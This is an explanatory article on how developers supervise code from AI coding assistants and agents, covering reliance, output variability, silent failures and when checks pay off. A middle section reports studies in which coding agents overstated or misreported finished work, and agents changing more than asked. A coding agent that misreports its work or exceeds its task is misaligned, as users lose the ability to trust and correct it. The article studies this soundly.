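# Learning to supervise AI-generated code: how unpredictable success and hidden failure shape checking, retrying and reliance

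## What it means to supervise code written by an AI

A coding assistant is software that writes or changes computer code using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Some assistants complete the line a programmer is typing, and others answer requests in a chat window. Coding agents carry out a task over many steps, editing files and running commands themselves. With any of these, a person still has to say what the code should do, look at the result and decide whether to keep it. Supervision covers everything a person does to keep AI-written code acceptable.

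Developers who supervise an AI have to judge code they did not write, and many find this demanding. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 57% said the same of dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

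### One small task, three kinds of assistant

Suppose a programmer is building an app for friends who eat out together. She needs a function, a named and reusable piece of code, that takes a bill and the number of people and returns what each person owes, rounded to the cent. If three people split a 100-dollar bill, rounding gives 33.33 dollars each, which adds up to only 99.99. A correct function therefore needs a rule for who pays the remaining cent.

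With line completion, she types the function's opening line and pale text appears after the cursor, proposing `return round(total / people, 2)` as the next line. This divides the total by the number of people and rounds to two decimal places. She presses a key to accept the line, or keeps typing and it disappears. The proposal is based on the code around the cursor, so she doesn't have to write a request. She can read it at a glance and decide in a second or two, and she will notice the missing cent only if she happens to think of a bill that doesn't divide evenly in that time.

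In a chat window she writes a request, such as for a function that splits a bill evenly and rounds each share. The reply is a block of code with a paragraph of explanation and perhaps a worked example. She can copy the code into her project, change a line first, or write back that the shares must add up to the total. Nothing enters the project until she puts it there. Her wording matters more than it did with completion, because a function whose shares add up to a cent less than the bill still does what she literally asked for.

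With a coding agent, she might type only that the payment screen should let people split the bill. The agent searches the project for the relevant files, writes the function, changes the screen, and writes some tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. It runs the tests, fixes whatever fails and reports that it has finished. If she watches, she sees a scrolling record of this work, and at the end she sees a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. On a team, the change usually becomes a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review before it joins the main code.

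The agent may also stop at a permission prompt, where the user approves or rejects an action before the agent carries it out. She then has to judge the action as well as the code. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code, so a run can cause harm even when the diff is clean.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to around ten actions and about 2,400 words of output. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). These are a vendor's data about its own product, and a language model classified the decisions. Still, the bill example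 shows a similar division. The programmer decides that the app should split bills. How to handle the odd cent looks like a detail of execution, and the agent will probably settle it unless she brings it up.

### The acts of supervision

Supervising AI-written code consists of specifying, checking, accepting, editing, retrying, interrupting and rejecting. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed division into seven stages, adapted from an older account by Sheridan of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots. The researchers developed the stages by watching 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then having each one draw the workflow as a diagram. The acts listed above correspond to most of the stages, though not one to one.

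| Act | In the bill-splitting task | Stage in the scheme of Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | State that the shares must add up to the total | Plan |
| Check | Read the diff; try 100 dollars among three people | Monitor, Review |
| Accept | Merge the change into the app | The end of Review |
| Edit | Correct the rounding line by hand | Manual Fix |
| Retry | Report the missing cent and have the agent try again | Teach |
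| Interrupt | Stop the agent when it begins to rewrite the tax calculation | Monitor, then back to Plan |
| Reject | Discard the change | None |

Two of their stages, Update Assets and Wait, have no row in the table. Update Assets means writing lessons into a file that the agent will read on later tasks, which amounts to specifying in advance. During Wait, the agent runs and nobody watches. Some participants used this time to instruct another agent, and one said he sometimes just watched YouTube. People can catch mistakes made during a wait only at review, if they catch them at all.

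Programmers more often repeat these acts in a cycle than perform each one once in order. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed more than eight hours of video in which programmers built software by conversing with an assistant and thinking aloud. The programmers set a goal, prompted, read the code quickly, accepted or rejected it, tried the program, noted what was wrong, and then either refined the prompt or took over by hand. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions by Tang and colleagues, which found that developers seldom specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. One developer whom Park and colleagues observed explained that a plan cannot include everything its writer intends, so the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the guesses become visible only at review.

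Developers mainly interrupt AI when working with agents, since an autocompleted line arrives before anyone could stop it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misread the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), that its approach was wrong or overcomplicated (54%), and that it had changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer stepped in because of risky commands (34%). To check the output, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs, and 38% relied on automated tests. These figures are self-reported, and developers may be less systematic in practice.

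*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* also cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 agent sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits (the saved versions of a project). Some of the other 56% may have been sound, since programmers also discard good code when they change their minds about the goal or when a first attempt has served its purpose.

### Reliance and trust

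Reliance means acting on the assistant's output, for example by merging the diff, pasting in the function or building the next feature on top of it. Trust is the expectation that the output will be good. Developers often have one without the other. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects their users, cites a 2025 survey by the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. It found that 84% of developers were using AI coding tools and that nearly half of those users did not trust the output. A programmer with a deadline may merge code she distrusts, while another may trust her assistant but still read every line because her employer insists on it.

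Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing correct output. The programmer with the bill overrelies if she merges the function that loses a cent. She underrelies if the assistant writes a correct function, which gives the odd cent to the first diner, but she rejects it because the style is unfamiliar and spends an hour writing an equivalent. That mistake is easy to overlook because it wastes an hour but leaves no bug.

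Calibrated reliance means relying on the assistant more where it is more often right and less where it is more often wrong. A single decision can show overreliance or underreliance, but calibration can only be judged across many decisions. Suppose an assistant gets 98 in 100 functions right when they format dates and 70 in 100 when they round money. A programmer who accepts nine in ten of both is not calibrated, because she treats the two kinds of work alike, though her overall acceptance rate may look sensible. Trusting the assistant slightly less on everything would not help her, because she would reject more of the good date code to catch a little more of the bad money code. She needs to accept the date functions after a light check and test the money functions with amounts that are awkward to round before accepting them.

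Wang and colleagues define the verifiability of an agent's output as *V* = E[*A*(*s*, *y*)], where *s* is the user's verdict on a piece of output, *y* is the true verdict, *A* measures how far the two agree, and E is the average over many outputs. If both verdicts are simply "right" or "wrong" and *A* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, *V* is the share of outputs that the user judges correctly. This single number is useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake users make. Out of a hundred functions, a user who accepts ten bad ones and a user who rejects ten good ones both score 0.9 if their other verdicts are correct. Telling overreliance from underreliance requires separate counts of bad outputs accepted and good outputs rejected.

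### From single lines to long runs

Programmers first supervised AI-generated code a line or a few lines at a time, using completion tools such as Copilot, which GitHub released as a preview in 2021. General chat assistants became popular from the end of 2022. In February 2025, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a style in which, by his own account, he accepted every change and no longer read the diffs. The work could change without many programmers going that far. In Stack Overflow's surveys, which Wu and colleagues cite, 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

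The runs also grew longer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request on Anthropic's Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Checking such a change the next morning is very different from accepting or rejecting a suggested line of code.

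It is hard to say how much code agents now write. The broadest current figure comes from GitHub, where agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. The count covers pull requests that began from an agent's first draft, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report. It does not measure what share of the lines an agent wrote, and a person may have reworked the draft heavily before merging it. GitHub also reported the figure itself, and it sells a coding agent.

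Individual companies report higher numbers, on weaker evidence. There is little doubt that AI's share of code is rising, but the size of that share is uncertain. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock-market listing, said Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. This figure is also self-reported, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution and that Anthropic concedes no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Google put its own share at 75% of new code in April, subject to engineers' approval. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey by the firm Sonar, whose respondents estimated that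 AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, and notes that the industry-wide share has not been measured.

### Learning from whatever results turn up

A programmer forms her habits of checking an assistant's code from what happened the last few times, because she has no record of how often it is right about dates or money. This worked well enough with older tools. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, rejects the same faulty line every time, so she learns the rule after a few rejections. But an assistant may produce different code for the same request, and wrong code often runs without producing an error. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers said that they often met output that was plausible but incorrect, and 41% said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or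 broken. These figures can reflect only the faults that developers noticed.

Sarkar and Drosos found that programmers built up trust in an assistant by repeatedly checking its work. This is a reasonable way to learn if the checks would expose any faults. In one of the videos they describe, a programmer building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates, and the assistant supplied a date picker that fetched the rate for a single day. He had wanted a range of days but had not said so, and he found the result satisfactory and moved on. Later he explicitly asked for a range in another part of the app, but the new code still fetched only one day. He attributed this to the single-day design he had accepted earlier.

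Even an observer with the full record of a session has the same difficulty. Anthropic judged whether sessions succeeded from signs in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved changes and the user's approval, but could not see whether anyone later used the code or discarded it. The programmer with the bill has much the same signs when she decides whether to accept the function. She tries splitting 90 dollars among three people and gets 30.00 each. The agent's tests also pass, but the agent wrote both the tests and the function, and Wang and colleagues warn that tests from the same source as the code are not independent evidence. If the tests also use only bills that divide evenly, the lost cent is a silent failure, meaning wrong output that passes the user's checks. She merges the change and remembers it as another success for the assistant.

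## What errors and successes teach the user

The programmer had two signs that the bill-splitting function worked, and both misled her. If she had misspelled a variable name, a compiler would have rejected the code within seconds and pointed to the line. Compiler feedback is deterministic, meaning that the same code under the same conditions always gets the same response. She can learn much less from an assistant's successes and failures, partly because they vary from one request to the next and many of the failures stay hidden.

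### Four signals compared

A programmer may learn that code contains a fault from a compiler error, a failing test, or a problem in software that people are already using. Often, though, she has only the assistant's output to judge by, and it looks plausible whether or not it is right.

| Property | Compiler error | Failing test | Assistant's plausible output | Production fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
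| Repeatability | Same code, same error | Usually the same result | Same request, possibly different code | Often depends on data, timing or load |
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Immediate, but without a verdict | Days to months |
| Location of the fault | Usually a file and line | The behaviour that failed; the cause may lie elsewhere | None | A symptom, often far from the cause |
| Completeness | Covers the language's rules, not the code's purpose | Covers only the cases someone wrote | None | Covers only the faults that users run into |
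| Independence from the code's author | Full | Depends on who wrote the test | None | Full |

The assistant's output doesn't indicate whether the code is correct, so the programmer has to judge that herself. Tidy layout and sensible names used to suggest a careful author, but they help her little here because a language model produces them as readily for wrong functions as for right ones.

A production fault is hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what the code should do, but it comes late. If diners complain that the app left them a cent short, the developer must trace the fault through months of changes. By then she may not remember whether she or the assistant wrote the rounding line, so she will probably fix the bug without revising her opinion of the assistant.

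The contrast between reliable old tools and an unreliable new one has limits. A compiler proves little about behaviour, so it accepts the function that loses a cent, which breaks no rule of any programming language. Tests can also be flaky, passing on one run and failing on the next with the same code, perhaps because they depend on the clock or a network connection. A developer who meets many flaky tests learns to rerun a failing test until it passes, and can miss a real fault that way.

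AI-generated code can pass most of its tests and still fail the task. In *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent attempted five reported problems in an astronomy library. On average, its changes passed 80% of the tests for a task, but it fully solved only one of the five. Five tasks are far too few to estimate a rate. One likely reason for the gap is that many tests in an existing project cover behaviour that the change doesn't affect, so they pass whether or not the agent has fixed anything.

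### Why the same request can give different code

A language model writes code one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable one.

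Suppose the assistant has written the opening line of the bill-splitting function, and the model gives `return` a 60% probability of being the next token and `cents` a 25% probability. Choosing `return` leads to the one-line version that loses a cent, while `cents` leads to a version that converts the bill to whole cents and shares out the remainder. If the programmer makes the same request twice, she may get a wrong function and then a right one.

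A language model's output often varies even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make it repeatable. This happens because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a total. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, by msuiche, gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> yields 0, but doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The AI company Thinking Machines concluded that varying batch sizes are the main reason identical requests get different answers, in an analysis that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. According to msuiche, its researchers sent one request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, which all matched for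 the first 102 tokens. A rounding difference changes the output only where two tokens are almost equally probable, but once the model has chosen a different token, it generates everything afterwards from different text.

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) found that identical requests produced code that differed in structure and correctness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on whole tasks by running coding agents ten times on each of 500 reported issues from real software projects. The study used three models, two scaffolds (the software through which a model edits files and runs commands) and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs.

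If an agent solved a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − *C*(*m* − *c*, *k*)/*C*(*m*, *k*), and the estimated chance that all *k* succeed is *C*(*c*, *k*)/*C*(*m*, *k*). Here *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that solved a task in eight of ten attempts has an estimated 98% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, but only a 62% chance of succeeding both times.

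One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so for more than a third of the tasks, success depended on which attempt the user got. The stronger Devstral-2 solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so its results still varied between attempts on about a quarter of the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

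Those were open models, weaker than the best commercial ones, but newer commercial models also vary from run to run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each model five times on engineering tasks written by experts. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and on at least one run for 36. For Claude Opus 5.5, the counts were 9 and 47, so it earned full credit on some runs but not others for 38 tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when a model had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one.

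A model's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score between benchmark runs but was the least consistent on individual tasks. Its overall score stayed stable because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. A company choosing a tool may care mainly about the average, but a programmer who needs one function depends on the result of a single run.

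A user also cannot judge how consistent an agent's results are by whether it takes a similar number of steps each time. Of the four models in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Claude varied least in the number of steps it took when it repeated a task, but its finished code changes were less alike (a similarity score of 0.13) than those of GPT-5 (0.29) or Gemini (0.42).

One good answer from an assistant shows only that it can get the request right. To learn how often it does, a programmer would need to see many more answers and know which of them were correct.

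### Counting successes with a weak check

Suppose an assistant writes 100 functions, 80 of which are correct. The programmer tests each one on an easy input, and all the correct functions and half of the wrong ones pass. She sees 90 successes and 10 failures, so she infers that the assistant is right 90% of the time. Her estimate is too high because 10 of the 90 functions she accepted are wrong, and she counted these silent failures as successes.

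If *r* is the share of outputs that are right and *m* is the share of wrong outputs that the check misses, the share that appears to succeed is *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*. Here *r* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.5, so the share is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The programmer sees only this total, and very different assistants can produce the same total.

| Right outputs per 100 | Wrong outputs that the check misses | Successes she sees | Wrong outputs she accepts |
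|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | 90 | 0 |
| 80 | Half | 90 | 10 |
| 60 | Three quarters | 90 | 30 |

More experience won't help her tell these assistants apart. After 1,000 functions she will have seen about 900 successes and will feel surer of the 90% figure, whichever row describes her assistant. To tell them apart, she would have to put at least some of the functions through a stronger check and compare the results.

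A weak check also looks sufficient, because the errors it misses pass as successes. The people who check least therefore form the best opinion of the assistant and have the least reason to check more. With the same assistant, a colleague whose check caught nine in ten of the wrong functions would see 82 successes and would probably stay careful, while someone who merged everything unread would see no failures until the software's users complained.

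### Tests and reports from the same model

A second check should reduce the number of silent failures, but how much depends on whether it can catch the errors that the first one missed. If it caught half of the ten wrong functions that got past the first check, five would remain. It could miss all ten if it repeated the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent has taken "split the bill evenly" to mean "divide and round". It writes a function that does this, and then a test that expects 33.33 dollars from each of three diners. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the function. If all ten wrong functions passed this way, the programmer would be more confident in them than before, because two checks had agreed.

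Wang and colleagues observe that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an assistant, so the tests usually come with the code. The programmer then has to check whether the tests express what she meant, which can take as much work as checking the code.

An agent's closing report is another sign of success that comes from the same source as the code. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with records of what the agents did. They drew 500 sessions at random from conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects, took one report from each session that had a suitable one, and kept the 435 reports within the study's scope. One researcher compared the claims in every report with the conversation and commands that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. They counted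 a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records could support, but the absence of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The share may differ elsewhere, because the sessions came from developers who agreed to publish their logs and included no private company code. The researchers also left some claims unresolved for lack of evidence, so the true share in this sample could be higher. An unfaithful claim doesn't always mean faulty code, though. For example, one agent correctly added four files to a list of six but then reported a total of fourteen.

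Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The mix of errors may be different among claims that users didn't question.

The most instructive cases are those in which a check really did pass, so a programmer who looked only for a passing result would have missed the failure. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported that it was done, leaving the pull request the user cared about unchanged. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had examined the previous version, which was still running. A third tested whether a plugin would start, using a simulated stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin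 should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

Once a user objected, dealing with the problem took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only problems that users noticed, and users who read the records might still have missed some. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught about 60% of those the team had identified. A detector that the team built around its own classification caught 87%.

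### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, and their intuition tends to improve with practice. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading, and practice can make people more confident without improving their judgment. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

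A compiler provides a kind environment for learning the rules of a programming language. A good set of tests comes close for the behaviour it covers. Accepting an assistant's code after a quick look creates a wicked learning environment. Silent failures mislead the programmer because they look like successes. Rejected code usually gives no feedback, so a programmer can underrely on the assistant for a long time without finding out.

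Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer later refined the idea in a 2015 article. They compared the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they have learned, and called the environment kind when the two match. A programmer may come to trust an assistant on short functions, whose faults she can see, and then rely on it for an overnight run that changes forty files. Her trust may be justified for short functions, but that experience gives her little evidence about the overnight run.

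Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts, such as firefighters, whose quick judgments were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't.

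Neither condition requires certainty. Poker players never know the next card, yet they can learn which hands are worth a bet. Programmers may likewise develop good intuition about an assistant even though its output varies between runs. If it handles dates more reliably than money, the kind of task is a useful cue, even though nobody can predict whether the next function will be correct. How long such cues last is less certain, because vendors replace their models every few months, and an update may remove a weakness that a programmer has learned to watch for and introduce a new one.

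The condition about feedback is harder to meet. A developer may judge dozens of outputs a day, which is ample practice, but for most of them she gets little outcome feedback, meaning later evidence of whether her judgment was right. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound. Someone who has become very good at interpreting compiler errors may feel just as sure when judging AI-written code, without having had the same chance to learn that skill. None of these psychologists studied coding assistants, so applying their ideas here is an argument by analogy. If the analogy holds, a programmer can make a wicked environment kinder by finding out more often whether her judgments were right.

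### Whether meeting errors builds skill

An assistant also affects which errors a programmer meets. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. They were asked to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could supply a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging.

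The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15.4%, though the paper gives it as 17%. The gap is fairly large (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, or about three quarters of a standard deviation) and statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with AI also scored lower.

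The groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. But debugging matters a great deal for supervision because it includes recognising that code is wrong and working out why.

The researchers watched recordings of the participants' screens and counted the errors each person encountered. The median was one error with AI and three without. Twelve people finished both tasks without any errors, and ten of them had the assistant. The errors in the group without AI also more often concerned Trio itself, such as a warning that the program had never waited for an operation to finish. Dealing with that warning requires some understanding of how the library works, which the quiz tested.

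Participants may have learned mainly from the errors they encountered. The large gap in debugging fits this explanation, as do the results of seven people in the AI group who asked the assistant only conceptual questions. They encountered many errors, resolved them on their own and averaged 65%, almost the same as the group without AI.

Other results fit less well. Two participants let the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood it. They averaged 86%, the highest score of any pattern. Four who repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify their code averaged 24%, the lowest. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more motivated may have asked better questions. Still, the results suggest that the effort to understand the code matters more than the number of errors, and that users learn little from an error the assistant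 resolves.

Shen and Tamkin randomised access to the assistant, not exposure to errors, so their design cannot settle what role errors played. Anthropic calls it a hypothesis in its summary, which seems right. People without AI also spent more time actively writing code, which could have helped by itself. A stronger test would give everyone the same errors and vary only whether the programmer or the assistant resolves them.

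The study lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the gap persists. It also used a chat assistant based on a model that is now old. People would probably encounter even fewer errors with a coding agent, since it fixes many before anyone sees them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that agents, too, improve productivity but harm understanding.

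### AI-written test cases in a classroom

An assistant can also be the source of the errors that a programmer learns from. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) tested this in a beginners' Python course at an American university. The students wrote the programs themselves, and the data cover 6,693 submissions from 215 of them. Every submission received pass or fail results from the instructors' tests. After a failing submission, some students also got a short hint in plain English from a language model. Others got a test case from the same model, with an input expected to make their program fail and the output it should give. The rest got only the test results.

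Only 66% of the AI-written test cases were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and the instructors' reference solution passed. The reference solution also failed another 24%, so the model had got the expected answer wrong. The remaining 10% exposed no fault in the student's program. About a third of the time, a beginner who was already stuck received a wrong or useless test case. The researchers had chosen a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to save money, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes.

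Students who received hints had more than twice the odds of eventually solving a problem than students who got no AI feedback. Students who received test cases showed no clear difference from that group. Even valid test cases were not associated with fewer further attempts. Heickal and Lan suggest this may be because beginners don't yet know how to work back from a failing example to its cause. The system randomised the kind of feedback but gave it only after failures, so the researchers treat all these results as associations, not proof of cause.

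The quality of the hints is also less certain than the quality of the test cases. Heickal and Lan could run each test case against a solution known to be correct, whereas the hints were rated by another language model, which judged 92.5% of a sample to be helpful. A professional who asks an agent to write tests for a new feature usually has no such solution. When a test fails, she has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong, and when they all pass, she may not consider that either could be wrong.

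## Choosing how to check generated code

The programmer tested the bill-splitting function with a bill of 90 dollars. A bill of 100 dollars would have taken no longer to test and would have exposed the lost cent. To choose a check well, she needs some idea of which faults it can reveal and whether finding them is worth the time.

### Which faults each check finds

A glance takes a few seconds and is enough to notice code with the wrong general form, such as a function that returns one number instead of a list of shares. But it misses mistakes in details that look familiar. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched a programmer accept a suggested call to a function named `handshake`, look for it in the project, and find that it didn't exist. The function he needed was named `do_dh_handshake`.

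Running the code would probably have caught that mistake too, because calling a missing function normally produces an error. A run also shows whether the result looks right for the inputs she tries, but it doesn't reveal faults that appear only with other inputs or under unusual conditions. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, gave some developers a function that wrote every uploaded file to the same temporary location before renaming it. The function works when one person tests it alone, but if several people upload files at once, their files can get mixed up.

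Reading the diff can reveal a fault on inputs she would never have tried, as well as changes she didn't ask for, such as a rewritten tax calculation. It is weaker at revealing what is missing. In another task set by Bappy and colleagues, the assistant's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change someone else's profile by sending a different ID. Each line did what it appeared to do, but the code never checked who was making the request. Reading also becomes less reliable as code gets more complex. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions, and they accepted more incorrect ones when the code was more complex.

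Comparing the code with the requirements is a better way to find omissions, as long as someone has stated the requirement. If the programmer's list includes "the shares must add up to the total", she will look for the code that ensures this.

To write an independent test, she works out the expected result from the requirement before looking at the code or the agent's own tests. She might require that when a bill of $100 is split three ways, the shares add up to exactly $100. Writing the test takes longer than trying the function by hand, but she can rerun it after every change. The test will miss cases she doesn't think of, and she can get the expected result wrong.

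Static analysis software scans code, without running it, for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a password written into the code or a database query assembled from text that a user typed. It would miss the lost cent, because a wrong rounding rule looks much like a right one. The analysis is usually quick, and most of the work is sorting through the warnings. Bappy and colleagues cite research by Johnson and colleagues, who found that developers misinterpreted warnings and lacked the context to judge how serious they were.

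Asking a colleague to review the code usually takes the most time, since the colleague has to read it and the programmer often has to wait. A colleague who didn't write the request may question an assumption the programmer never noticed, such as that a bill should be split evenly even when one diner had only soup. But the colleague faces the same long diff and may assume the programmer has already tested it.

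The order of the checks by effort is only approximate. Comparing one function with a one-line requirement takes less time than reading a diff that spans forty files, and rerunning an existing test takes almost no effort.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that the code contains a fault, *d* the chance that the check finds the fault if there is one, *L* the cost of missing it and *c* the cost of the check. On average the check saves *q* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

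*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of an assistant's changes contain a fault (*q* = 0.05) and a ten-minute check finds 60% of those faults (*d* = 0.6). Whether the check is worth doing depends on how much harm a missed fault would cause.

| Code | Cost of a missed fault (*L*) | Average saving | Worth ten minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | 30 minutes | 0.05 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.9 minutes | No |
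| Internal report | 5 hours | 0.05 × 0.6 × 300 = 9 minutes | Almost |
| Payment code | 40 hours | 0.05 × 0.6 × 2,400 = 72 minutes | Yes |

The answers for the script and the payment code hold even if the estimates are poor. A check that found every fault in the script would still save only 1.5 minutes on average. For the payment code, the check is worth doing as long as *q* × *d* is above 10/2,400, or about 1 in 240. For the internal report, a slightly higher *q* or *d* would reverse the answer.

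The rule can also show whether a second check is worth adding. If the payment code passes the first check, the chance that it still contains a fault is *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*), which is 0.02/0.97, or about 2.1%. Another ten-minute check that finds 60% of the remaining faults saves about 30 minutes on average. If it tends to miss the same faults as the first check and finds only 10% of those remaining, it saves about 5 minutes and isn't worth doing. In the extreme case, rerunning tests that the agent has already run and passed takes little effort but will find almost nothing new unless the code or its environment has changed.

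Programmers rarely know *q* or *d*. Silent failures make *q* look lower than it is. To measure *d* in everyday work, a programmer would have to know how many faults got past her check, which she usually learns late or never. She could instead measure it by checking code with known faults, but people seldom do this in everyday work. The harm from a missed fault is easier to judge, at least roughly. Most programmers can tell that a mistake in payment code would do far more harm than one in a script they will delete tomorrow.

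Time spent investigating sound code that looked suspicious belongs in *c*, but people easily forget to count it. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of checking, which is learning how often the assistant is right about a certain kind of work. This helps with later decisions, so it can make sense to check an unfamiliar kind of task more thoroughly than the rule suggests.

### How early studies described checking

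Barke and colleagues observed 20 programmers, 15 of them from academia, using Copilot on set tasks for about 20 to 40 minutes. The programmers talked through what they were doing as they worked. They moved between two modes. In acceleration mode, they knew what they wanted to write and used Copilot to write it faster. In exploration mode, they were unsure how to proceed and used Copilot's suggestions to find an approach.

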